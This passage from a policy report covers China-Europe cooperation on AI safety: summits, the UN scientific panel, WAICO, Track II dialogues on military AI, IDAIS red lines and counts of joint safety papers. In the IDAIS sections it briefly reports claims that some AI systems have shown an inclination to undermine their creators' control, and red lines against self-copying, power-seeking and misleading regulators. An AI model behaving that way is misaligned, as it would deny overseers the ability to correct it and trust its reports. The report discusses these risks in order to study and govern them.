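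The report may also have influenced Chinese rules. In July 2026 the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of discussions among officials and experts, discussed that summer's meetings. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the session without naming the speakers, some of whom said that the report's risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in "Chinese AI law". China has no general AI law, so they probably meant guidance and standards, and Chinese drafters could have reached similar categories independently. Even so, a shared list of risks would make it easier for the two sides to decide what to test.

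### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, in the same resolution that set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and reports once a year. Its mandate excludes military uses.

The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the Scientific Panel on AI, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed 40 of them. Guterres stressed that members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer. The General Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, for terms that end in February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. China and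 European governments voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The two Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. Four members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers: Schölkopf, Anna Korhonen, Mennatallah El-Assady and Piotr Sankowski (ELLIS, 2026). Joelle Barral, a French research director at Google DeepMind, is also a member (Dawn, *UN unveils independent panel on AI*). Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel.

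The panel overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report* in people and purpose, but every UN member had a say in creating the panel. That matters to China, which was not among the governments that ran the summits. The overlap also saves some effort because Bengio and Schölkopf already know the evidence.

In its first report, presented in Geneva in July 2026, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, and that reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This makes it easier for the Chinese and European members to sign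 the same report, but governments still have to decide how to respond.

### What governments said in Geneva

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session of the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, and representatives from more than 170 countries attended, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. One of the four main debates was on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

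Roberto Viola, the Commission official who spoke for the EU, called for a credible and independent scientific basis for discussion and warned against countries racing for technical advances whatever the consequences. In its statement, the EU also raised harm to children, attacks on power grids and payment for people whose work AI companies use. The American delegate, Katie Strickland, stressed AI adoption and economic growth.

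China's interests were closer to what most governments had asked for beforehand. In the written consultations, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack computers, data and trained people. Most other groups put safety first. On the second day of the Geneva session, Sun Xiaobo, China's coordinator for AI affairs, was in Shanghai promoting the World AI Conference. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, he emphasised equal benefits for developing countries and did not mention dangerous models.

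Training people in poor countries to test AI models would serve both priorities, because a country that can test models for itself is safer than one that has to trust a foreign company. The EU could offer such training jointly with China without settling which priority matters more. Neither side announced any such plan in Geneva.

Several speakers at the July forum thought it gave developing countries their first real chance to influence global AI governance, but others found the discussion abstract. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for a third. The panel has a three-year mandate, so its members have more time to develop a common approach.

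### China's action plan

Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in July 2025, building on the initiative that Xi Jinping launched in 2023. Most of the plan's 13 points concern innovation, infrastructure, data, standards and help for developing countries, and it treats the UN as the main channel for global AI governance.

In the plan's point on safety, China proposes regular risk assessments, a system for testing and evaluating AI, and ways to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. British or French testers would object to little in these ideas, which resemble the preparations for an AI emergency that Singer recommended to Britain in 2024. But the plan doesn't name an office to receive warnings or specify what the sender would have to reveal.

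No European government appears to have formally endorsed the plan. In December 2025, France spoke favourably of China's broader Global Governance Initiative rather than of the plan itself. Europeans could still take up the plan's safety point alone by asking China which of its authorities would exchange information about threats, and with whom.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

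Russia, Belarus and Serbia were the only European founders of the global AI co-operation body. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists 10 founders from Africa and 12 from Asia. Speakers at the July forum therefore understated African participation, though they were right that no Western country had joined. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the membership at 38 in August, but European reports in October still gave the original 29.

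Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) lists technological exchange and joint research among WAICO's stated aims, so the organisation could in principle bring specialists together. The first projects that Xi announced were training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather warning system, none of which involves testing models for dangerous abilities.

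Two researchers in Europe drew different conclusions in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS. One of them, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, argued that China wants WAICO to make the Chinese approach to AI, including state control of information, look normal. He reasoned that WAICO could do this without replacing the UN, by training officials and helping to set standards that members then promote elsewhere. He called Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe.

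Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, saw WAICO mostly as a new organisation for projects China already runs with individual countries. She found little information about its funding or how it would work. But she noted that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. She thought WAICO could make the world safer if it encouraged stricter testing.

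Caster's concern is strongest where officials from member states learn to regulate online speech, because a government could use that training against its critics. It matters less for testing whether a model can help build a weapon. Blablová's hope depends on Chinese developers accepting stricter tests from an organisation that mainly promises wider access to AI. WAICO has not announced a testing programme, so Europeans would gain little technical knowledge by joining now.

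### How Europeans have responded

Serbia's decision to join WAICO is the clearest European response so far, and no EU member has joined. As a candidate for EU membership, Serbia will eventually have to adopt the AI Act, but it can belong to WAICO in the meantime.

In October 2026 diplomats told Rapporteur, a Brussels news service, that Beijing had offered the European Commission a place. The Commission had told experts from national governments about the offer that week, according to Philenews, a Cypriot news site that relayed the story. Interfax reported that on 23 October the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied that the Commission had received an official invitation. Both accounts could be true if Chinese officials made the offer informally. Regnier said that the EU was already working on AI risks with like-minded partners at the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD. He added that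 it had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI.

EU countries that belong to Pax Silica, and the EU itself, would risk a quarrel with Washington if they joined WAICO, which has no known safety programme. In August American officials drafted a letter warning 35 governments that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and competing organisations, according to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. It was unclear when or whether they would send it. The EU signed up to Pax Silica in June, and so did Germany, Greece and the Netherlands.

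In late October a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman invited more countries to join WAICO, according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. If WAICO starts testing models, European institutes could offer to compare results without asking their governments to become members.

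### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, most of which had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

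The members test models together to find out whether their methods agree. In one exercise, testers gave two models the same prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, and looked at how well their safeguards worked in each. In another, they tested AI agents, which are harder to judge because testers have to follow a chain of actions, not just one answer. Small differences in set-up, such as how many attempts a model gets or which tools it can use, can change the result. Institutes that find these differences early can fix their methods before a government relies on them.

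Chinese specialists could contribute a lot to tests in Mandarin, and they know how Chinese companies build their models. There is no public sign that China has asked to join the network or that members have formally refused to admit it. The simplest explanation for its absence is that the network grew out of a leaders' meeting China did not attend and China had no comparable body at the time the network began. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched three months later, could now send people, but it is an association of institutions rather than a government institute.

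Security is also a reason, because tests for dangerous abilities can help an attacker and members may hold confidential information from developers. American officials in particular would be unlikely to share either with China. Europeans could exclude the most sensitive tests and still compare findings with China on, for example, whether a model's safeguards work equally well in Chinese and French.

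The network's new name has added to the Chinese complaint that the West is losing interest in safety. Yao makes a similar point about Britain and the United States, which both renamed their institutes. The complaint is only partly justified for Britain, because its institute has kept testing models, including Chinese ones, for dangerous abilities.

### Where specialists can exchange methods

Chinese and European engineers also work on the same documents at the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. In *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (Wang, 2026), the chair of the ITU's security standards group said that China was the group's largest partner and that Europeans wanted to be more involved. He was speaking to Chinese state media at a conference in China, so he was probably being somewhat polite. The group deals with subjects such as digital identity,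 which relate more to ordinary computer security than to a model escaping human control.

Another ITU group works on AI benchmarks, which were the subject of a workshop in Geneva on 8 July 2026. That week the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry, called on organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and capacity to evaluate models.

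| Forum | China's part | European part | What specialists can exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not Seoul | EU and France signed all four closing texts; Britain refused Paris | Very little; diplomats agree on wording |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Advisers and contributors | British secretariat; advisers from several states and the EU | Judgements about published research |
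| UN scientific panel | Two members | Members from several states | Judgements about published research |
| Global Dialogue | Took part as a UN member | EU and national delegations | Mostly government positions |
| WAICO | Founder and host | Serbia, Belarus and Russia; no EU member | Joint research is an aim; no safety testing announced |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Outside | Britain, France and the EU | Test methods and results |
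| ITU technical groups | Largest partner in the security group | Engineers and companies | Draft standards and benchmarks |

Only the network of institutes clearly lets participants exchange both methods and results on advanced models, and China is not part of it. The ITU's benchmarking work is the nearest substitute that includes both sides. Before the 2027 summit, the Swiss hosts could build on it by asking one Chinese and one European institute to run the same set of harmless tests on an open-weight model and publish where their results differ.

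## Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and European experts

Since 2024, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a conflict-mediation organisation in Geneva, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have brought Chinese and European experts together to discuss AI and international security, mostly the military uses of AI. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, gathers well-known scientists from China and the West. Both series are unofficial, so participants can discuss accidents and dangerous models in more detail than is found in official summaries of government talks.

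### Who convenes, who pays and how an idea reaches officials

An unofficial dialogue usually has a host on each side. The hosts choose the participants, set the agenda and decide what to publish. Private foundations often pay. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have run a similar series between China and the United States since about 2019, funded by the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The participants meet quietly in neutral countries. Funders can also take part. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, gave some of the closing remarks at one session, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. CISS's summary of the European series does not name a funder.

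The hosts of these dialogues normally keep individual remarks private. A Chinese military academic can then admit that a targeting system might fail without anyone reporting the remark as the Chinese government's position, and a European can try out a concession that no minister has approved. But outsiders can't tell who agreed to what, or who objected.

Participants may later brief a ministry or help draft an official text. Some hosts also invite officials to part of the meeting. CISS has particularly direct access to officials because it does research for China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, according to the biography printed with Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. HD has worked in China since 2008 and is used to dealing with governments, but it is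 not part of any European government.

### The Tsinghua–Geneva series

HD's representatives proposed military AI as a subject when they met CISS in October 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and HD Hold a Dialogue on “Artificial Intelligence Security Governance”* (2023). Four rounds followed in 2024 and 2025. The second round was held online in May 2024. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and HD Hold the Second Round of China-EU Dialogue* (2024) lists the Chinese army's National Defense University, the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute among the participants' institutions. Participants worked through peacetime scenarios at sea and on land in which software that advises commanders leads to unintended escalation.

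The hosts set out the results in Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), which is dated April 2026 and which Tsinghua CISS posted on its website in June. It sorts the risks into four groups:

- technical weaknesses, such as biased algorithms, opaque reasoning, and openness to attackers who feed a system misleading inputs or corrupt its training data
- human factors, including automation bias, which is the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement
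- problems in real operations, when a system malfunctions or people misread what it is doing, and when deepfakes add to the confusion
- strategic instability, because AI may make states quicker to use force and deepen the mistrust between them

According to the English text, participants identified a "common set" of these risks. In the Chinese version, the experts only discussed them, and the title calls the document an interim report. The difference may be a translator's choice. Few specialists in any country would dispute the list, so it was probably easy to agree on.

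The land scenario concerned AI-enabled weapons in a conflict zone. If such a weapon kills the wrong people, the fault may lie with the algorithm, the operator or the commanders overseeing both, and the experts wanted rules that establish in advance how to determine responsibility. They also distinguished technical design standards from operational policies. For instance, an engineer can make a weapon better at recognising ambulances, but only a military command can ban its use near hospitals.

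Chinese and European experts discussed AI weapons in Seoul in September 2024. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the Third Round of China-EU Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), both sides thought that these weapons would not change the basic principles of the laws of war. They called for stricter standards for identifying targets, and for a person to take part in the decision to use force (a human "in the loop"). Two of the Chinese guests had taught or done research at the National Defense University.

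The summary recommends introducing confidence-building measures in phases. Governments should begin with core technical risks such as bias and unreliable systems, and learn enough about each other's technical approaches to avoid misreading them. They should also increasingly cooperate on identifying risks and exchange information so that they can respond quickly to technical vulnerabilities and serious incidents. This order is politically sensible because officers can discuss biased data in general terms without revealing much about their own weapons. But it leaves the measure governments would need most urgently in a crisis until late in the process.

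### A civilian vessel mistaken for a threat

The summary only outlines the maritime scenario, in which a military decision-support system misidentifies a civilian vessel. Such a system combines data from radar, cameras and radio to label each nearby vessel and may recommend a response, but a person still gives the order. The summary leaves out whose ship is involved and where the incident happens.

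Suppose that a European frigate is patrolling a busy Asian strait in peacetime and its system labels a Chinese fishing boat as hostile. Mistakes of this kind can be common even when a system is accurate. If one vessel in every 1,000 is really hostile, and the system catches it but also mislabels 1 per cent of the harmless ones, then for 1,000 vessels:

999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false alarms, against 1 correct alarm

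An officer who believed every alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. These figures are invented, but they show why bias in the training data and automation bias are worse together than separately. Bias in the data produces extra alarms, and automation bias makes the crew believe them.

At their fourth round, in Munich in February 2025, more than 30 scholars discussed measures for the design, deployment and use of AI and for managing incidents, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Applied to the frigate, the summary's proposals would work as follows:

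| Stage | What goes wrong | Proposed measure | What the summary leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, years before | Developers train the system on too few local fishing boats | Reduce bias and improve reliability | Which tests the system must pass, and whether the other side sees the results |
| Deployment, months before | The crew doesn't know when the system tends to fail | Research on explaining a system's decisions; better understanding of technical differences | Whether a navy must tell others that it uses such a system |
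| Use, within minutes | An officer accepts the label and fires a warning shot that hits the boat | Slow the decision down and leave the final say to a human | How long to wait, and what to do if there is no time |
| Incident, within hours | Beijing takes the mistake for a deliberate attack | Communicate and respond promptly | Who calls whom, how soon, and what the caller must disclose |

Slowing down is the hardest of these to agree on. Waiting for a second opinion may keep a captain from making a mistake if a boat is harmless, but it adds to the danger if the boat is hostile, and no navy will want to be the only one that waits. The summary says that urgent situations may leave little time for careful human judgement. It recommends balancing efficiency and safety but does not specify what that balance should be. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around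 Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the apparent trade-off between security and ethical or legal concerns has helped to deadlock global talks on military AI. She sees confidence-building measures as a more promising tool.

Prompt communication would be easier, but the experts do not specify an office, a deadline or any wording. If the frigate's government tells Beijing that its software made a mistake, it accepts blame and may reveal a weakness that an enemy could use. If it says nothing, Beijing may assume that it acted deliberately. Beijing may also doubt a claim of software error, since a government that had ordered an attack could make the same claim. In a short notice, the government could give the time and place of the incident, say that nobody had ordered an attack, and promise to preserve the system's records for a later inquiry. This would not prove its innocence, but it might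 be enough to stop Beijing from retaliating on the first day.

### Obstacles, and a request for observers

The summary names three main obstacles. First, people often cannot explain an AI system's decisions, and countries have different rules on data access and on what developers must disclose. Second, automated processes can move faster than the people supposed to supervise them. Third, private companies now build much of the technology, which weakens governments' control over it. In the maritime case, a defence ministry might want to explain an error honestly but find that its supplier could not say why the software applied the wrong label.

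The experts want the dialogue to continue on a regular schedule and to follow policy needs more closely. In the English text, they therefore ask for representatives of "defense, foreign policy, and governance institutions" to attend as observers. In the Chinese version, they ask only for "official representatives", where appropriate, and don't mention defence. CISS may have preferred not to commit China's military to anything in Chinese, though this is a guess.

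The English request is more useful because defence officials would have to carry out most of these measures, and the Chinese readout of the official talks with Britain listed none from either country. But Europe has no single defence ministry to invite, so HD would have to approach individual governments, perhaps starting with those whose navies sail in Asian waters.

In February 2026, before the summary came out, more than 20 experts met in Munich for the fifth round of the series to discuss how criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors might misuse advanced AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the 5th Round of China-Europe Dialogue on AI* (2026). They compared the risks of open-source and closed models and discussed how a system for monitoring and reporting AI incidents might work. This subject is closer to civilian AI safety than the naval scenario is, and it may be easier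 for the two sides to discuss because neither has to treat the other's armed forces as the source of the danger.

German and Chinese experts discussed AI risk assessment in Beijing and Shanghai in December 2024, as part of a wider dialogue that interface's *Track 2 Dialogue* (2024) describes. A group of European and Chinese lawyers meets every year to discuss how international law applies in cyberspace, and held its fifth meeting in Suzhou in October 2025, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Sino-European Expert Working Group on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*. The group's work is relevant to deciding which state, if any, would be responsible if an AI agent broke into a computer system.

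### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more public and focus on the most advanced civilian models. Four scientists convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, states on its page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* that it accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories.

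At Ditchley the participants called for research and policies to prevent "unacceptable risks" from advanced AI. They were more specific in Beijing in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should be able to do any of the following:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
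- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

To enforce these lines, the experts wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. International auditors would check each country's rules, and a country that fell short would lose access to global markets for its AI. Developers would have to prove their systems were safe, and both developers and government funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The market penalty is the least realistic part, because China and the EU cannot agree on car tariffs and seem unlikely to let foreign auditors decide which AI models they may export.

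The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, discussed enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. It produced the three proposals that Scott Singer recommended to Britain a month later. Under the safety assurance framework described in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited tests. The developer of a model above them would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it, and monitoring would continue after release.

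Someone still has to decide what counts as "close to a red line". Nobody can yet measure a model's tendency to seek power as reliably as engineers measure physical loads. The scientists admit that testing gives only a coarse picture and ask for more research. Futurism complained that the statement covered what to do at length but gave little detail about the risks or how they might arise.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on deception by AI systems. Its participants, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and Fu Ying, said some existing systems had shown the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design.

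In April 2026, participants at the Royal Society in London discussed the misuse of AI. In a statement reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack abilities that previously only states had. They asked leading AI countries to develop their own capacity to test models, and to use a "legal compact" to require tests and delayed release above agreed thresholds. They also asked for biological safeguards, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material.

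The London signatories also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of their training data. Yao and Zhang both signed, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Their support is notable because China's representative at Bletchley had defended open release. European testers could propose this filtering to a Chinese developer and point out that prominent Chinese scientists support it.

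### Evidence that the meetings influence policy

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). A press report, reposted on Slashdot as *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, interpreted the officials' presence as tacit endorsement. But officials risk little by expressing enthusiasm in a private meeting. A year later, China's final standards for generative AI still left out frontier risks.

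Zhipu AI is the clearest example of the dialogues' possible influence on industry. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and two months later the company became the Chinese signatory of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The Beijing meeting may have made it easier for the company to sign the commitments, but many other developers signed them too.

Zeng Yi's case is a better test of whether participants carry ideas from these dialogues into official texts. He signed the first three IDAIS statements, and in May 2024, two months after the Beijing statement, he helped form the French and Chinese presidents' declaration on AI. The declaration contains nothing like a red line, as it should have if one participant could carry a proposal that far. Zeng may have argued for one and lost, or he may never have raised the idea.

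Chinese leaders now talk about loss of control more directly. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes Xi Jinping's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xi also asked for early warning and emergency response systems. These resemble the Venice proposals, but there is no evidence that he or his speechwriters took them from there. Other Chinese leaders had already spoken of preventing loss of control by 2024, and China's own researchers could have suggested the warning and response systems.

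The evidence that international contact changed institutions is somewhat stronger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s, and says their inclusion in international forums and statements played a part in its history. One of Carnegie's examples is the Bletchley summit, an official event, so the case is better evidence for the influence of foreign contact in general than for that of unofficial dialogue.

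In Europe, ways the dialogues could have influenced policy are easier to find than evidence that they did. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed the Venice statement, chaired the committee that drafts European standards for the AI Act. Sana Khareghani, who signed at Ditchley, had run the British government's Office for AI. In neither case did any known rule or decision follow from the meetings. The World Economic Forum (2025) referred to the Beijing statement when it proposed "behavioural red lines" for AI, but it is not a government and cannot enforce them.

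These dialogues have a worse record on military AI. Chinese and European experts in Seoul had agreed on the need for accountability and human involvement, but China later declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI, as did the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

Critics can fairly object that the participants select themselves. People who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic AI risk mostly believe in it already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese or European experts in general think. Several participants, including Bengio, Yao, Zhang, Russell and Xue Lan, also sat on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Europeans are also poorly represented. Of the 25 signatories the organisers list for Beijing, only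 Toby Ord and Robert Trager are listed at European institutions, both at Oxford.

This also weakens some of the evidence of influence. Singer, who passed the Venice proposals on to Britain, works at the Carnegie Endowment, whose president had signed them. The Berggruen Institute co-hosted the meeting, its president signed the statement, and its magazine, Noema, published it. These links do not make the proposals wrong, but the spread of ideas between friendly institutions does not show that sceptical officials accept them.

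Chinese institutes' closeness to the state is another problem. CISS depends on ministries for some of its research, and a serving Chinese military academic is unlikely to criticise official policy in front of foreigners. Europeans may therefore mistake a polished version of the government's position for independent opinion. But this closeness also makes CISS worth talking to, since a completely independent Chinese scholar would probably have nobody in the ministry to brief. Some European participants also have state ties. The Swedish Defence Research Agency, for example, is a government body. As a precaution, Europeans can reasonably treat what Chinese participants say as a sign of what Beijing might accept, and look for confirmation in Chinese rules and official texts.

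In May 2026 Sun Chenghao of CISS, who had moderated part of the fourth round, suggested that other nuclear powers, including Britain, join the understanding between China and the United States that humans must control nuclear weapons (AI Safety in China summarises his articles). This proposal could show whether unofficial dialogues can influence government policy, because Britain and China could adopt it in a single sentence and anyone could then trace the idea back to Sun.

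## Joint technical research on AI safety

Chinese and European scientists write thousands of AI papers together every year, but probably only a hundred or so concern safety, even if safety is defined broadly. Their best-known joint work on safety consists of reviews and research agendas, and experiments by mixed teams are harder to find. No government programme appears to fund such teams, or to pay for Chinese and European safety researchers to visit each other's laboratories.

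### How rare joint safety papers are

In *AI entanglements*, a study supported by the German Foreign Office, the Berlin China research institute MERICS counted nearly 37,000 English-language AI papers with both Chinese and European authors between 2017 and 2022. Their share of Europe's AI research doubled, while their share of China's grew more slowly.

The United States is China's largest single partner in AI research. Chinese and American researchers co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in about a decade, with Britain a distant second among China's partners, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). But European countries together seem to publish with China at least as often as the United States does, though the two counts come from different databases. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), which draws on nearly two million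 AI papers published up to 2021, reports that China lagged behind Europe and the United States in international collaboration in the 1990s and now challenges them for the lead.

In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. It trained a machine learning model to identify them, using a broad definition of safety that includes security and related concerns, and counted only articles with English titles and abstracts. Of these articles, about 12 per cent had an author at a Chinese organisation and 18 per cent had one at a European organisation.

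These are separate totals for each side, and nobody appears to have published a count of safety papers with authors from both. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* tracks pairs of countries but leaves out any year in which a pair published fewer than 25 papers together. If researchers in China wrote ten safety papers a year with colleagues in each of a dozen European countries, none of those papers would appear in the data.

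A rough estimate is still possible. If safety made up the same 2 per cent of joint papers as of AI research in general:

37,000 × 0.02 = 740 papers in six years, or about 120 a year

The true figure may be lower, because Chinese organisations are less prominent in safety research than in AI research as a whole. Most of the 120 papers would also have little to do with frontier models. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the half-year before May 2024. Under the observatory's broader definition, Chinese safety papers averaged about 94 a month from 2019 to 2024, so perhaps one in six concerns frontier safety. At that rate, Chinese and European researchers would have co-written about 20 frontier safety papers a year, and surely fewer in 2017, when large language models hardly existed.

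A smaller sample also suggests that European partners are uncommon. In May 2025 Concordia AI listed ten recent technical papers from Chinese safety researchers, on subjects such as deception and removing dangerous knowledge from models. The only foreign partners it named were Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and the National University of Singapore, although it did not list every partner for two of the papers.

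Research on AI bias, a related field, has better data on which countries write papers together. *Whose fairness?* (2026) finds 60 papers with Chinese authors and ranks pairs of countries by the number of papers they wrote together. The United States and Britain rank first with 29, and the United States and China rank fourth with 13, so no European country can have written more than 13 with China.

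European researchers have many possible partners in China. China produced 6,772 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, compared with 2,588 for Germany and 2,471 for Britain, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*. China's yearly output grew by 365 per cent, about three times as fast as Britain's or Germany's. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranked second and third among the world's organisations, and the Technical University of Munich was the only European one in the top ten.

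### What Chinese and European experts have written together

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had contributors from Concordia AI, Oxford, Maastricht University and the Alan Turing Institute, among other institutions. Scott Singer, who also worked on the report, and his Carnegie colleague Jane Munga call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date, although it is a review and not a joint experiment.

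Smaller groups have written about particular dangers. Yawen Duan, a research manager at Concordia AI, co-authored a paper on the minimum precautions developers should take when AI systems do AI research themselves. The first of the red lines that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024 concerns the same danger.

The most useful joint text for planning shared experiments is the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists have now drawn up twice. Singapore's government organised both meetings, which suits China and the Europeans well because neither has to invite the other or explain such an invitation at home.

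More than 100 participants from 11 countries attended the first meeting, on 26 April 2025. They worked from a draft by an eight-member committee that included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and commented on it in several rounds. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers technical research and leaves out policy. It divides the subject into three areas:

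- risk assessment, which includes better tests, more precise measurement and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without stealing it
- development, which means specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and checking that it does so
- control, which means watching a system after release and stepping in when it misbehaves

Researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence took part. The Europeans included Agnes Delaborde of France's INESIA, Simon Moeller of the EU's AI Office, three members of Britain's institute, and academics from Oxford and Cambridge. All contributed as individuals.

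The 2025 document identifies "areas of mutual interest", research that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. Its examples include risk thresholds, risk-management standards and some methods of verification and evaluation. It compares this sharing to that between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but exchange information about air safety. The comparison is too favourable to the AI industry, because both aircraft makers must satisfy the same strict regulators on each side of the Atlantic, whereas a Chinese AI company faces binding tests for frontier risks only if it sells to Europe.

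A second meeting in May 2026 produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its three lead writers include Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge. The Chinese contributors now also included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, and two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Lisa Soder of the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, therefore contributed to the same text as employees of companies subject to that law, though they may never have spoken to each other.

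Europeans had less say in running the project. Five of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee work at Chinese institutions, and none works at a European one.

The second edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse showed that prevention alone was not working. On cyberattacks, it calls for harder tests of what models can do, tools that help defenders repair software faster, and shared reporting of serious incidents. On open-weight models, it calls for research into what a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. It describes careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Both kinds of work would directly help Europeans who run Chinese models.

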